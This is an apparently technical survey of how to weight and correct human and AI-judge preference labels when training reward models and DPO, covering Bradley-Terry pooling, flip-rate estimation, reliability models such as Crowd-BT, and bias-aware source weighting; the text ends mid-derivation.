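# Weighting human and AI preference labels and correcting for their noise in reward model training

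## Mixed preference data and what simple pooling learns

Developers train language models on preference data so that the models give answers people like better. Each comparison in the data consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label that marks one response as preferred. Human annotators once supplied nearly all the labels, but AI judges now do much of the labeling. These judges are language models prompted or trained to pick the better of two responses. A dataset often holds labels from both sources, typically a small number from people and many more from a judge. The simplest way to train on this mixture is simple pooling, which ignores the source of each label and gives every comparison the same loss function and weight. Simple pooling is the baseline that more complex methods need to outperform.

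Comparisons are popular because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, for both people and models. Lambert adds in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the preferred response need not be correct, since the label only ranks it above the other and both may be wrong. Annotators often rate how strongly they prefer a response on a five- or eight-point scale, but reward model training usually uses only their choice.

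### The loss

A reward model is a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score r. Training one on comparisons requires a rule that connects scores to labels. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, in which the chance of a preference depends only on the gap between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 0.85 gives 70%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

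Now write u for the margin, the model's score for the response labelled as preferred minus its score for the other. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model by maximum likelihood means minimising the average, over all comparisons, of

−log σ(u)

This loss is 0.69 at a margin of zero, 0.13 at a margin of 2 and 2.13 at a margin of −2, so the comparisons that the model ranks wrongly affect its training most. With a linear score, this is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book. They also note that comparisons identify only differences in score, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged.

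Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model itself on the comparisons. The loss is the same −log σ(u) with a different score inside it, the implicit reward

β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives response y to prompt x, π₀ is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, and β is a constant that controls how far π may drift from π₀. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, give the short derivation. Suppose the aim is to maximise expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from π₀ (a measure of how far apart two distributions are). The best policy is then proportional to π₀ × exp(r/β). Solving for r gives the implicit reward plus a term that depends on the prompt alone, and that term cancels in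 the margin. Arguments about margins therefore carry over from reward models to DPO.

### Why datasets mix sources, and what they should aim at

Cost is the main reason for mixing human and AI labels. Lambert puts the 2026 price of one human preference at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and that of an AI label at less than a cent. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) uses $1.30 per human comparison, the low end of an estimate from published crowdworker costs. Its synthetic comparisons cost $0.0102 each for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summarisation, including the cost of generating the responses. At a price ratio of 130 to 1, spending 90% of a budget on human data still buys 14.4 synthetic comparisons for every human one.

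The other reason is coverage. Annotators make mistakes on complex material or on subjects beyond their expertise, while language models miss nuances that people catch. Ai2's *Hybrid Preferences* starts from the observation that the two do well and badly on different cases. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a working pipeline that combines them. Annotators label a "gold" set under a strict protocol, and language models guided by those human preferences produce "silver" labels. The pipeline trains a Bradley–Terry reward model on the silver labels, tests it on the gold labels, and then searches for new pairs that resemble the model's failures. Nobody outside the companies knows how the latest commercial models balance the two sources.

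Labels in a mixture can only be called wrong relative to a target, which throughout is the preference of a stated human population. The population must be stated because it determines which labels count as wrong. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical college admissions chatbot that learns from its customers' feedback. Most of the customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. The labels all come from humans and are sincere, and they are right for the population of customers but badly wrong for the students who most need the advice.

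Preference data from humans is not always a usable training target either. One of the human datasets that Banerjee and colleagues tested infers preferences from Reddit comment scores, and models trained on it performed worse than the untrained baseline in all three model families. Comment scores reflect humour and visibility as well as helpfulness.

### Random noise and systematic bias

The flip rate, ε, is the probability that a label is the reverse of the target label. *ROPO* (2024), a method for training on noisy preferences, uses the standard model of random noise, in which ε is the same whatever the responses contain. One rate is enough for both kinds of mistake because swapping the order of the two responses turns a wrong "A" into a wrong "B".

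People add this sort of noise when they judge the same pair differently on different occasions. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged pairs of chatbot answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. If the preference for each pair is fixed and each judgment independently flips it with probability ε, the two judgments agree with probability (1 − ε)² + ε², so 68% agreement implies a flip rate of 0.2. This estimate is rough because the sample is small and because it assumes one flip rate for every pair, although agreement was 74% where the first choice had been strong and 59% where it had been slight.

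Systematic bias is error in a consistent direction, and the same study has a clear example. Each pair contained one answer that drew on stored facts about the user and one that did not. Among the pairs on which participants felt strongly, they chose the answer with memory 45.0% of the time. A GPT-5.2 judge, which had the same memories in its prompt and saw each pair in both orders, chose it 67.2% of the time. Averaging repeated runs of the judge would remove its random errors but not this bias.

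AI bias also varies with the judge and the kind of pair, and two judges can be biased in opposite directions. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on pairs in which one response was a padded version of the other. Llama 3.3-70B chose the longer response 44 percentage points more often than the shorter one, while Claude Sonnet 4 chose the shorter one 12 points more often. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports a length bias in three of four judges and none in the fourth.

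Lambert offers a rule of thumb: human data is high-noise and low-bias, AI data low-noise and high-bias. The AI half fits what Banerjee and colleagues saw when they ran their labelling judge 32 times on each pair. On average 92% of its votes on helpfulness, and 88% on summarisation, matched the majority for that pair. (Consistency of this kind is no evidence that the majority vote matches what people prefer.)

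Human labels may not always have low bias. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two datasets of human feedback and found inconsistency that was systematic and leaned in one direction. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Their evidence comes from ratings, much of it on value-laden questions, and they accept that inconsistency can fairly be described as random error when one response is plainly better. It is therefore reasonable to assume low bias for a question like "which summary is clearer?", but that assumption is doubtful for "which answer is more harmful?"

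Noise and bias do different things to a preference rate. Suppose the target population prefers response A with probability p. After random flips at rate ε, the share of labels that favour A is

½ + (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

With p at 70% and ε at 0.2, that share is 62%. As long as ε is below one half, random noise moves a rate towards one half but never past it, whereas bias can move it past.

### What pooling estimates

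Take one kind of pair, A against B, with many labels from each source. People supply n labels and favour A at a rate p. The AI judge supplies N labels and favours A at a rate q. Multiply the loss on each human label by a source weight w, and write d for r(A) − r(B). The total loss on these pairs is

−(w n p + N q) log σ(d) − (w n (1 − p) + N (1 − q)) log σ(−d)

Setting its derivative in d to zero gives

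σ(d) = (w n p + N q) / (w n + N)

A model flexible enough to reach this optimum learns a weighted average of the two preference rates. Simple pooling is the case w = 1, where each source's weight is proportional to its number of labels.

Suppose people supply 1,000 labels, 70% of which favor A, and an AI judge supplies 9,000, 40% of which favor A.

| Weight on each human label | Weighted labels for A | Total weight | Learned preference for A |
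| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (simple pooling) | 4,300 | 10,000 | 43% |
| 4.5 | 6,750 | 13,500 | 50% |
| 9 | 9,900 | 18,000 | 55% |
| 45 | 35,100 | 54,000 | 65% |

With simple pooling, the reward model learns a 43% probability that A is preferred, so it scores B above A even though people prefer A by more than two to one. Giving human labels a weight of 4.5 only makes the model indifferent between the two. A weight of 9 makes the human and AI labels count equally and raises the probability to 55%, which puts A first but by much too small a margin. No finite weight reaches the human rate of 70%.

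Random noise alone could not have produced this result. If the 9,000 AI labels had the same 70% target and a flip rate of 0.2, they would favour A 62% of the time, and pooling would give 62.8%. The judge would have to reverse three labels in four for random flips to lower the rate from 70% to 40%.

Increasing the number of AI labels from 9,000 to 90,000 makes the result worse, lowering the pooled rate to 40.3%. At Banerjee and colleagues' prices for helpfulness data, the original mixture would cost $1,300 for the human comparisons and about $92 for the AI ones. The human comparisons would therefore make up 93% of the cost but 10% of the weight.

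Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*, describe a slightly different baseline for image generators, which averages the loss within the human set and within the synthetic set, then adds the two averages. In the example, this is equivalent to the human weight of 9. They show that this baseline is also biased in general, because a judge's errors push the labels in a consistent direction. Xia and colleagues say the same of mixing a few human labels into many AI labels, and warn that doing so may even reinforce the bias.

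With 1,000 human labels on one kind of pair, it is better to discard the AI labels, because the human rate has a standard error of only about 1.4 percentage points, while the AI judge has a 30-point bias. But real datasets have few human labels for each kind of pair. With ten labels, the standard error is about 14 points, and a judge with a modest bias may well be closer to the truth than the human rate.

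Language-model datasets rarely repeat an exact pair, so "the same kind of pair" in the formula has to mean pairs that the model treats alike. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) makes this precise. A reward model scores an internal representation of each response, so responses with the same representation must get the same score. The cross-entropy loss above the best achievable then splits into two parts. One measures the preference information lost when the representation merges responses, and the other measures how far the remaining preference rates are from any that a single score could produce.

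The other qualification is that averaged preferences need not be transitive, whereas scores always are. Dong and colleagues give an example of three responses in a cycle, each preferred to the next two thirds of the time. The log-odds around the cycle add up to 3 log 2, but score differences around any cycle add up to zero, so no reward model fits all three preferences. Mixing sources can cause a milder version of this problem even when each source follows Bradley–Terry perfectly. For example, people might score A two points above B and B equal to C, while the judge scores A equal to B and B two points above C. Weighting the two sources equally gives average preference rates of 69% for A over B, 69% for B over C and 88% for A over C. A Bradley–Terry model that matched the first two rates would predict about 83% for the third.

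When the rates conflict, the fit has to compromise. Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the label but that the model does not see, such as the label's source in a pooled dataset. They prove that with hidden context, if every pair of responses is equally likely to come up, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their average probability of beating the others, which is the voting rule known as the Borda count. Changing the mix of sources changes those averages, so adding enough AI labels can reorder the responses even if no person's preferences change.

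Experiments on whole datasets give some reason to worry about pooling. Banerjee and colleagues spent $13,000 on mixtures with 95% to 99% of the money on human data, and nearly every mixture did worse than the better of the two sources alone. For Llama-3.1-8B on summarisation, the mixtures won between 52% and 56% of comparisons with reference summaries, against 59% for human data and 72% for the best synthetic run. An AI judge scored these comparisons, which is a further limitation. The sources also differed in prompts and responses as well as labels, and training included a round of imitating the preferred responses. The results are therefore evidence against naive mixing in general, but they give little indication of how much of the damage came from label bias.

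### Where only one source has labels

The model learns the weighted average only on the kinds of pairs that both sources label. If the AI judge labels all the coding prompts and people label only chat, a fully flexible model could fit the two regions separately. On the coding prompts it would learn the judge's preference rates, and changing the source weights would not alter those rates, because multiplying a loss by a positive constant does not move its minimum.

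Source weights can still matter there, but only indirectly. One reason is that the model uses shared parameters across regions. If training on human chat labels makes it reward length less, its scores on code change too, and a larger human weight strengthens the effect. Pham and colleagues rely on this sharing when they note that corrections on human-labelled examples can influence predictions elsewhere. Weights also matter when capacity is limited, because a model that cannot fit both regions has to make errors somewhere, and the weights affect where. Regularisation, which penalises large parameters, also forces a trade-off between fitting one region and fitting the other.

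How strong these effects are in a large network is an open question. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained image classifiers on two classes, weighting one between 1/256 and 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights shifted the decision boundary early in training. After many passes over the data, their effect almost disappeared, because the network could fit every training example and no longer had to trade one error for another. A language model fine-tuned to detect paraphrases behaved the same way. A penalty on large parameters (L2 regularisation) restored some of the effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports the same difference between L2 and dropout.

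Both studies weighted classes rather than sources. Preference training is also short (Banerjee and colleagues ran DPO for two passes over the data), which probably keeps it in the early phase, where weights still have an effect. But giving human labels a source weight of 9 does not guarantee that they have nine times the influence on the trained model.

### Three remedies

Changing the weight moves the learned rate between the two sources' rates, which are 40% and 70% in the example. The learned rate equals the human rate only if the judge's labels get zero weight.

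A noise-corrected loss has the same optimum on randomly flipped labels as on clean ones, so with an assumed flip rate of 0.2, it would turn a noisy 62% back into 70%. On the biased labels, the same correction would turn the judge's 40% into 33% and move the model further from what people prefer.

To estimate and subtract the bias, we need some comparisons labeled by both a human and an AI. If these show that the judge's estimate is 30 points too low on this kind of pair, adding 30 points recovers the 70%. Xia et al. and Pham et al. build this correction into the DPO loss.

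## Measuring how reliable each source is

Before choosing a source weight or a corrected loss, developers need a rough estimate of how often each source is wrong. The cheapest way to get one is to have two people and the AI judge each label the same few hundred pairs, then count how often they agree.

### Flip rates from a doubly labelled sample

Two labels for the same pair differ when exactly one of them is wrong. Write εH for the human flip rate and εA for the judge's. If errors are independent, two people disagree at the rate

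2εH(1 − εH)

and a person and the judge disagree at the rate

εH + εA − 2εHεA

In a hypothetical sample, two annotators agree on 73% of pairs, and an annotator and the judge agree on 70%. Solving 2εH(1 − εH) = 0.27 gives an annotator flip rate of εH ≈ 0.16. The second equation then gives the judge's flip rate, εA = (0.30 − 0.161) / (1 − 0.322) ≈ 0.205. Counting every disagreement with an annotator as the judge's mistake would give 0.30, which is too high because some of those disagreements are the annotator's mistakes.

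With 300 pairs, each agreement rate has a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points. The resulting standard errors are about 0.02 for εH and 0.04 for εA, so a 95% interval for the judge's εA runs from roughly 0.12 to 0.29. This is enough to show that the judge is far better than chance, but not that it is noisier than the annotators. Halving these standard errors would take four times as many pairs.

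The equations also have a second solution, in which people are wrong 84% of the time and the judge 79.5%. Agreement rates can't rule this out, because two sources that are usually wrong agree as often as two that are usually right. The assumption that people are right more often than not has to come from outside the data.

The sample should be drawn at random from the pairs the judge will label in training, since a sample of easy pairs makes every source look reliable. *Metric Match* (2026) instead proposes choosing a subset on which the judge agrees with other language models about as much as it does on the full dataset. This could reduce the number of human labels needed, but only if agreement between models predicts agreement with people well.

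A single flip rate also doesn't show the direction of the errors. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) treats the human label as the truth and uses two rates, one for each answer the human might have given. To apply this to length, suppose people prefer the longer response in half of all pairs, and the judge agrees with them on 90% of those pairs but only 60% of the others. It disagrees with people 25% of the time, the same rate as a judge that flips a quarter of its labels at random, but it picks the longer response 65% of the time instead of 50%. With 300 pairs, each rate is estimated from about 150, which gives standard errors of 2 and 4 percentage points.

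### Estimating scores and reliability together

Most mixed datasets have only one label for most pairs, and an agreement rate doesn't distinguish obvious choices from close ones. Joint estimation addresses both problems by fitting each source's reliability together with the response scores.

The classic method, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, is a form of expectation–maximisation (EM). It starts with a guess at each source's reliability and computes the probability that each label is correct. It then re-estimates the reliabilities from those probabilities, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. Suppose the sources have the flip rates above and both answers are equally likely beforehand. If an annotator picks A and the judge picks B, the odds in favour of A are (0.84/0.16) × (0.205/0.795), or about 1.35 to 1, so the probability that A is correct is about 57%. If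 both pick A, it is 95%.

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) use this method to prepare data for DPO. They estimate how likely each annotator is to give each answer (A, B or a tie) for each possible true answer, then train on the inferred labels. *RE-PO* (2025) combines the two stages, updating the language model and the estimates of the annotators' reliability in the same loop.

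There are two common ways to write reliability into the Bradley–Terry formula, where d is again r(A) − r(B). Crowd-BT, from Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, is a flip model:

P(source picks A) = ησ(d) + (1 − η)σ(−d)

Here η is the chance that the source reports the true preference, so it equals 1 − ε. It is 0.5 for someone who guesses and close to 0 for someone who has misread the instructions and answers backwards. The scaled model multiplies the score difference instead:

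P(source picks A) = σ(βs d)

A source s with βs = 0 guesses, and one with a negative βs answers backwards.

| Score difference d | Scaled, β = 1 | Flip, η = 0.8 | Scaled, β = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 73% | 64% | 62% |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 73% |
| 4 | 98% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 79.9% | 95% |

The last two columns are almost the same for close pairs but differ for obvious ones. A source with η = 0.8 still gets a fifth of its labels wrong however large the gap in quality, whereas a source with β = 0.5 makes fewer mistakes as the gap grows. The flip model therefore suits errors such as mixing up which response came first, while the scaled model suits a judge that goes wrong mainly when the responses are close. The doubly labelled sample needs some easy pairs because the two models can't be distinguished using close pairs alone.

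### Fixing the scale and the sign

Only the product of βs and d affects the scaled model's predictions, so doubling every score and halving every β leaves them unchanged. One β therefore has to be fixed. The natural choice is to set the human β to 1, because σ(d) is then the human preference rate, which the reward model is supposed to learn. If people were twice as sensitive to quality as the judge and the judge's β were set to 1 instead, the reward model would rank responses the same way but predict a 73% preference where the human rate is 88%.

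Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, let β vary with facts about the annotator and solve the same problem by making β the sum of a known part and a learned part. For a mixture of two sources, the known part could be 1 for every label and the learned part an adjustment for the judge. Their loss is convex in the scores for fixed reliabilities and in the reliabilities for fixed scores, but not necessarily in both at once. They therefore alternate gradient steps between the two, and their proof of convergence requires a starting point near the true values.

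The ambiguity in sign is more dangerous. Flipping the sign of every score and every β leaves all the products unchanged, so a reversed ranking fits the data equally well, and a language model trained on the reversed scores would learn to produce the worst responses. Fixing the human β at +1 removes the ambiguity in principle, but training can still settle on a poor solution if it begins from a bad starting point. *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (2019) describes an earlier model with a signed reliability for each annotator, which has the same ambiguity. Crowd-BT has it too, if each η is replaced with 1 − η when the scores are reversed.

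Chen and colleagues simulated 100 annotators who gave 4,000 labels on 100 items. When the average annotator was right two thirds of the time, plain Bradley–Terry put 80.0% of item pairs in the correct order and Crowd-BT 86.9%. When the average annotator was right only a third of the time, the figures were 17.1% and 10.9%, so Crowd-BT's ranking was even closer to the reverse of the correct order than the baseline's. They then tested each annotator on five pairs with known answers and used the results as Crowd-BT's starting point, which raised its figure to 89.7%.

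### How much learned reliability helps

*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) fits the scaled model with an EM algorithm that allows each worker's β to lie anywhere from −1 to 1. At each step, a worker's β rises if they tend to choose the items that currently score higher and falls if they tend to choose the lower-scoring ones. After each round, the algorithm rescales the scores to a standard spread and adjusts every β to match.

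The scaled models gain little on real data. On 250,249 judgments by 4,091 workers about which of two faces looks older, the method ordered 79.21% of pairs correctly, against 79.17% for Crowd-BT and 79.01% for a Bradley–Terry model that treats all workers alike. The dataset's creators had already removed poor workers, which left little to correct. On 11,763 comparisons of reading difficulty, the method scored 69.59%, Crowd-BT 70.02% and plain Bradley–Terry 68.04%. The methods differed clearly only when the researchers added fake workers who guessed, always chose one side or answered backwards. As the share of fake workers rose to 44%, plain Bradley–Terry got much worse and the scaled models held up best.

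When the labels come from people and one AI judge, reliability is easier to estimate in one respect, because there are only one or two reliabilities to estimate and thousands of labels for each. But there is less to gain if the judge is already decent.

In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) apply signed reliabilities to reinforcement learning, where a learned reward guides a simulated robot. They first tested the method without a robot, using four simulated experts who each labelled different pairs. A run counted as correct if the correlation between the learned reward and the true reward was above 0.5. The table gives the share of 200 runs that were correct.

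| Experts | Scores start at zero | Large random starting scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 reliable, 1 guessing | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

When the scores start at zero and all reliabilities start equal, the first step is nearly the same as simple pooling, so the majority determines the direction of the ranking. The reliabilities then diverge, and experts who disagree with the emerging ranking lose influence or their labels are inverted. When the scores start at large random values, the first updates favour experts who agree with the random ranking. In a larger test with ten experts and every possible mix of types, starting the scores at zero succeeded in about 99% of runs when reliable experts outnumbered reversed ones.

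The method also worked on robot tasks. When one of four experts gave reversed labels on a task of sweeping an object into a hole, the method reached about 85% success, while pooling stayed near zero. On a walking task with two reliable experts, two who guessed and one who gave reversed labels, it earned a return of about 950, while a flip model with the same reward network earned at most 850.

But these experts contributed equal numbers of labels. In a dataset with nine AI labels for every human one, the learned ranking will mostly reflect the judge's labels, so the judge's β will largely measure its agreement with itself. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) therefore warns against reading such parameters as measures of correctness. Training on the human labels first, and only then updating the judge's β, should reduce this problem.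 A judge that agrees with people on 70% of pairs will not get a negative β overall, but it could get one on a narrow topic.

### Which way to err

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. They simulated people whose choices followed the scaled model in small grid worlds, and compared three learners: one that knew the true β, one that assumed β = 1, and one that estimated β from 20 answers about rewards it already knew. Assuming β = 1 hurt most when the simulated people were much noisier than β = 1 implies. The learner that estimated β did about as well as the one that knew the true β.

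Setting β too high can distort the learned scores because the model then treats mistakes as very unlikely. Suppose someone picks the worse of two responses whose true scores differ by 2. The model gives that choice a probability of 12% with β = 1, but only 0.25% with β = 3, so fitting the model will distort the scores a great deal to make the choice more probable. Ghosal and colleagues prove that the likelihood of the true reward after a mistaken choice falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. If people make no mistakes, the true reward remains a best fit for any β, and a low value only makes the estimated reward less certain.

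They also ran a study with seven people. Estimating β helped with demonstrations, which slippery controls made hard to give, but made no clear difference for comparisons, where people were already close to optimal.

Erring low on β is safest when each kind of pair has few labels. These learners saw only five answers at a time and chose among 1,000 candidate rewards. With many AI labels on the same kind of pair, a β that is too low inflates the scores. If the judge prefers A 62% of the time, β = 0.5 implies a human preference of 73%, and β = 0.25 implies 88%. Noise-corrected losses exaggerate preferences in the same way when the assumed flip rate is too high.

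### Shared errors and real disagreement

All of these estimates depend on errors being independent, but people and language models probably share some. Suppose people flip 16% of labels and the judge flips 25%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 4% of pairs. If both are wrong on 8% instead, perhaps because a confident tone misleads them both, they agree on 75% of pairs and the formula gives the judge a flip rate of 13%, about half the true figure. Collecting more double labels would make this estimate more precise but would not correct its bias.

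Agreement between AI judges is even weaker evidence. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) describes a legal dataset that one language model had annotated. Three other models reannotated all 2,400 responses, and only 1.2% of the resulting preference pairs changed direction. If the errors were independent and equally common, this would imply a flip rate of 0.6%. More plausibly, the models share many of their mistakes, so the result shows that the labels barely depend on the choice of judge but is weak evidence that lawyers would agree with them.

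Annotators can also disagree without anyone making an error. Suppose everyone reports their preference accurately, but on every pair 84% of people prefer one response and 16% the other. Two people chosen at random will agree 73% of the time, as in the worked example. The equation then gives a flip rate of 0.16, even though no annotator made a mistake. If the target is the population's preference rate, correcting for those "flips" would turn a real 84% into 100%.

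Asking the same people again helps separate mistakes from real disagreement, because a person who repeats their choice while disagreeing with a colleague probably means it. If people agreed with themselves 90% of the time and with each other 73% of the time, mistakes would account for a flip rate of only about 0.05.

The EM methods also have this weakness. Huang and colleagues assume one hidden true preference for each pair, although they describe it as a statistical summary, not an objectively correct answer. They also give contested pairs less weight in training, which is sensible if the minority was careless but also discounts sincere disagreement. Inverting labels is riskier, and Hosseini and colleagues warn that their method could override valid minority preferences.

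### Differences that one reliability cannot describe

A judge may be good at some subjects and poor at others, which an overall flip rate can hide. If a judge's flip rate is 0.10 on everyday chat and 0.45 on medical questions, and medicine makes up a fifth of the sample, the overall rate is only 0.17. With 60 medical pairs out of 300, the standard error on the medical flip rate is nearly 0.10, which is small enough to detect a gap this large but not a modest one. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (2026) separates a judge's sensitivity to the ranking that judges share from its remaining disagreements with them, and suggests adding a dimension for subject area. Flip rates can also vary from pair to pair within a subject.

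A single β also assumes that people and the judge rank responses in the same order and differ only in how sharply they distinguish them. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, drop this assumption and give people their own scores. They collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 AI judges, with pairs shown in both orders. Their model adds a constant to each judge's log-odds for whichever response came first:

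log-odds of picking A = s(A) − s(B) ± b

The position effect b is added when A comes first and subtracted when A comes second, so judgments in both orders can be used to separate b from the judge's scores s. Even after this correction, the judges' preferences differed systematically from people's.

Length and style are harder to isolate than position, because swapping the order of the responses doesn't change them. A judge that favours long answers and a judge that correctly finds the long answers better can produce identical labels. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) proves that ordinary comparisons can't distinguish these cases, no matter how many are collected. Showing the judge two versions of the same content, with and without the feature in question, makes the bias measurable.

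Developers can also estimate an AI judge's flip rate from the confidence it reports. A judge that reports 95% confidence on a pair has a flip rate of 0.05 there if its confidence is accurate. But AI judges are often overconfident, as *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work, so developers first need to check the reported confidence against human labels, allowing for noise in those labels too. If annotators flip 16% of labels, a well-calibrated judge will agree with them on only 81% of the pairs where it reports 95% confidence. Agreement of 70% on those pairs would imply that the judge is right about 79% of the time.

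## Setting a fixed weight for each source

Developers have two reasons to give human comparisons more weight than AI ones, because the AI judge may make more random errors and its errors may be biased in one direction. With the flip rates from the worked example above, random errors justify weighting each human comparison only about 1.15 times as heavily as an AI one, while even a small bias can justify weighting it 20 or more times as heavily.

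### What a noisy label is worth

Suppose response A scores z points above response B, and a source flips its labels at rate ε. By the earlier formula for random flips, the chance that its label favours A is

P = ½ + (1 − 2ε)(σ(z) − ½)

Fisher information measures how precisely such labels determine z. For one label, it is the squared slope of P with respect to z, divided by P(1 − P). An estimate of z from n labels, each with information I, has a variance of about 1/(nI). When the two responses are equally good, σ has a slope of ¼, so P has a slope of (1 − 2ε)/4, and P(1 − P) is ¼. Each label therefore carries information of (1 − 2ε)²/4, compared with ¼ for a clean label. At a flip rate ε of 0.2, a label carries 36% as much information as a clean one.

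*Application of information-percolation method to reconstruction problems on graphs* (2018) gives the same factor as a general limit. Random flips at rate δ shrink the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two possible signals to at most (1 − 2δ)² of its original value. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) bound the error of a noise-corrected DPO loss, and the bound scales as 1/((1 − 2ε)√n). By this bound, n labels flipped at rate ε are as good as n(1 − 2ε)² clean ones.

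These values can be calculated from agreement rates without solving for the flip rates. If two annotators have the same flip rate, (1 − 2εH)² equals twice their agreement rate minus one. If they agree on 73% of pairs, each of their labels is therefore worth 0.46 of a clean one. Similarly, (1 − 2εH)(1 − 2εA) equals twice the agreement rate between an annotator and the judge, minus one. If they agree on 70% of pairs, this product is 0.40. Squaring it and dividing by 0.46 shows that each of the judge's labels is worth 0.35 of a clean one.

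The best weight depends on the loss. Fitting the ordinary loss −log σ(u) to one source's labels on close pairs gives a score difference of about (1 − 2ε)z, with a variance of about 4 divided by the number of labels. Now combine n human labels at weight wH with m AI labels at weight wA. The mean of the combined estimate is proportional to

wH n(1 − 2εH) + wA m(1 − 2εA)

and its variance, on the same scale, to wH² n + wA² m. The squared mean is largest relative to the variance when each weight is proportional to 1 − 2ε.

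A noise-corrected loss undoes the shrinkage by dividing each label's effect on the score by 1 − 2ε, which also magnifies the noise. The best weight is then proportional to (1 − 2ε)². *Learning from Multiple Corrupted Sources, with Application to Learning from Label Proportions* (Scott and Zhang, 2019) derives the same rule from a bound on the error of a classifier trained on several noisy datasets with corrected losses. If both kinds of flip are equally common, the bound is tightest when each dataset's total weight is proportional to n(1 − 2ε)², where n is the dataset's size.

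In the example, the human-to-AI weight ratio is 0.46/0.40 = 1.15 on the ordinary loss and 1.15² = 1.32 on a corrected one. These weights barely improve on simple pooling. With 1,000 human and 10,000 AI comparisons, the best weighting gives as much information about close pairs as 3,938 clean labels would, while simple pooling gives as much as 3,931. Human labels have a slightly larger advantage on obvious pairs, but the information ratio never exceeds 1.6, however large the score difference.

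Noise justifies giving one source a much larger weight than another only when the other source's labels are close to random guesses. On the ordinary loss, the judge would have to flip about 47% of its labels to justify giving human labels ten times the weight. Scott and Zhang give an example with ten datasets of 100 labels each, nine with a flip rate of 1% and one with a flip rate of 49%. Their error bound is about 15 times as large with equal weights as with the best weights.

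Correcting for noise can also give the AI judge more weight than human annotators. In a check on 50 summarisation pairs, Banerjee and colleagues found that two annotators agreed with each other on 60% of pairs, and with the AI judge that scored the experiment on 78% and 66%. Taken at face value, those rates give a human label less than half the weight of an AI label. But with only 50 pairs, each rate has a standard error of six or seven points, which is too imprecise to set a weight from. The larger sample of 300 pairs is also inconclusive, because its interval for the judge's flip rate, 0.12 to 0.29, allows a human weight anywhere from 0.9 to 1.6.

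If noise were the only problem, there would be little reason to buy human labels. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (van Rooyen and Williamson, 2015) suggests multiplying each source's price by a penalty for noise and buying from the lowest result up. With 1/(1 − 2ε)² as the penalty and the helpfulness prices above, the equivalent of one clean label costs $2.83 from people and about $0.03 from the judge.

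### What bias adds

Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024), in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, study how to combine a small dataset from the target population with a larger one from a cheaper source. They minimise

(1 − α) × (average loss on the n human comparisons) + α × (average loss on the m AI comparisons)

plus any regularisation penalty. (Their data are "original" and "surrogate" examples, here replaced by human and AI comparisons.) The source share α is the fraction of the total weight that goes to the AI set. Setting it to 0 trains on human data alone, and setting it to 1 trains on AI data alone. Simple pooling is α = m/(n + m).

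The best share has an exact formula in a simple case, estimating the mean of a Gaussian distribution. Suppose the target is a list of d numbers, where d now counts parameters and no longer stands for a score difference. Each human data point is the target plus independent noise of variance 1 in every coordinate. Each AI data point has noise of the same kind but is centred on a different list. The squared bias, B, is the squared distance between the two lists.

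Minimising the weighted squared loss gives (1 − α) times the human average plus α times the AI average. The bias moves this estimate by α times the distance between the lists, which adds α²B to the expected squared error. The noise in the two averages adds (1 − α)²d/n and α²d/m. The total risk is therefore

R(α) = α²(B + d/m) + (1 − α)² d/n

Setting the derivative to zero gives

α* = (d/n) / (B + d/m + d/n)

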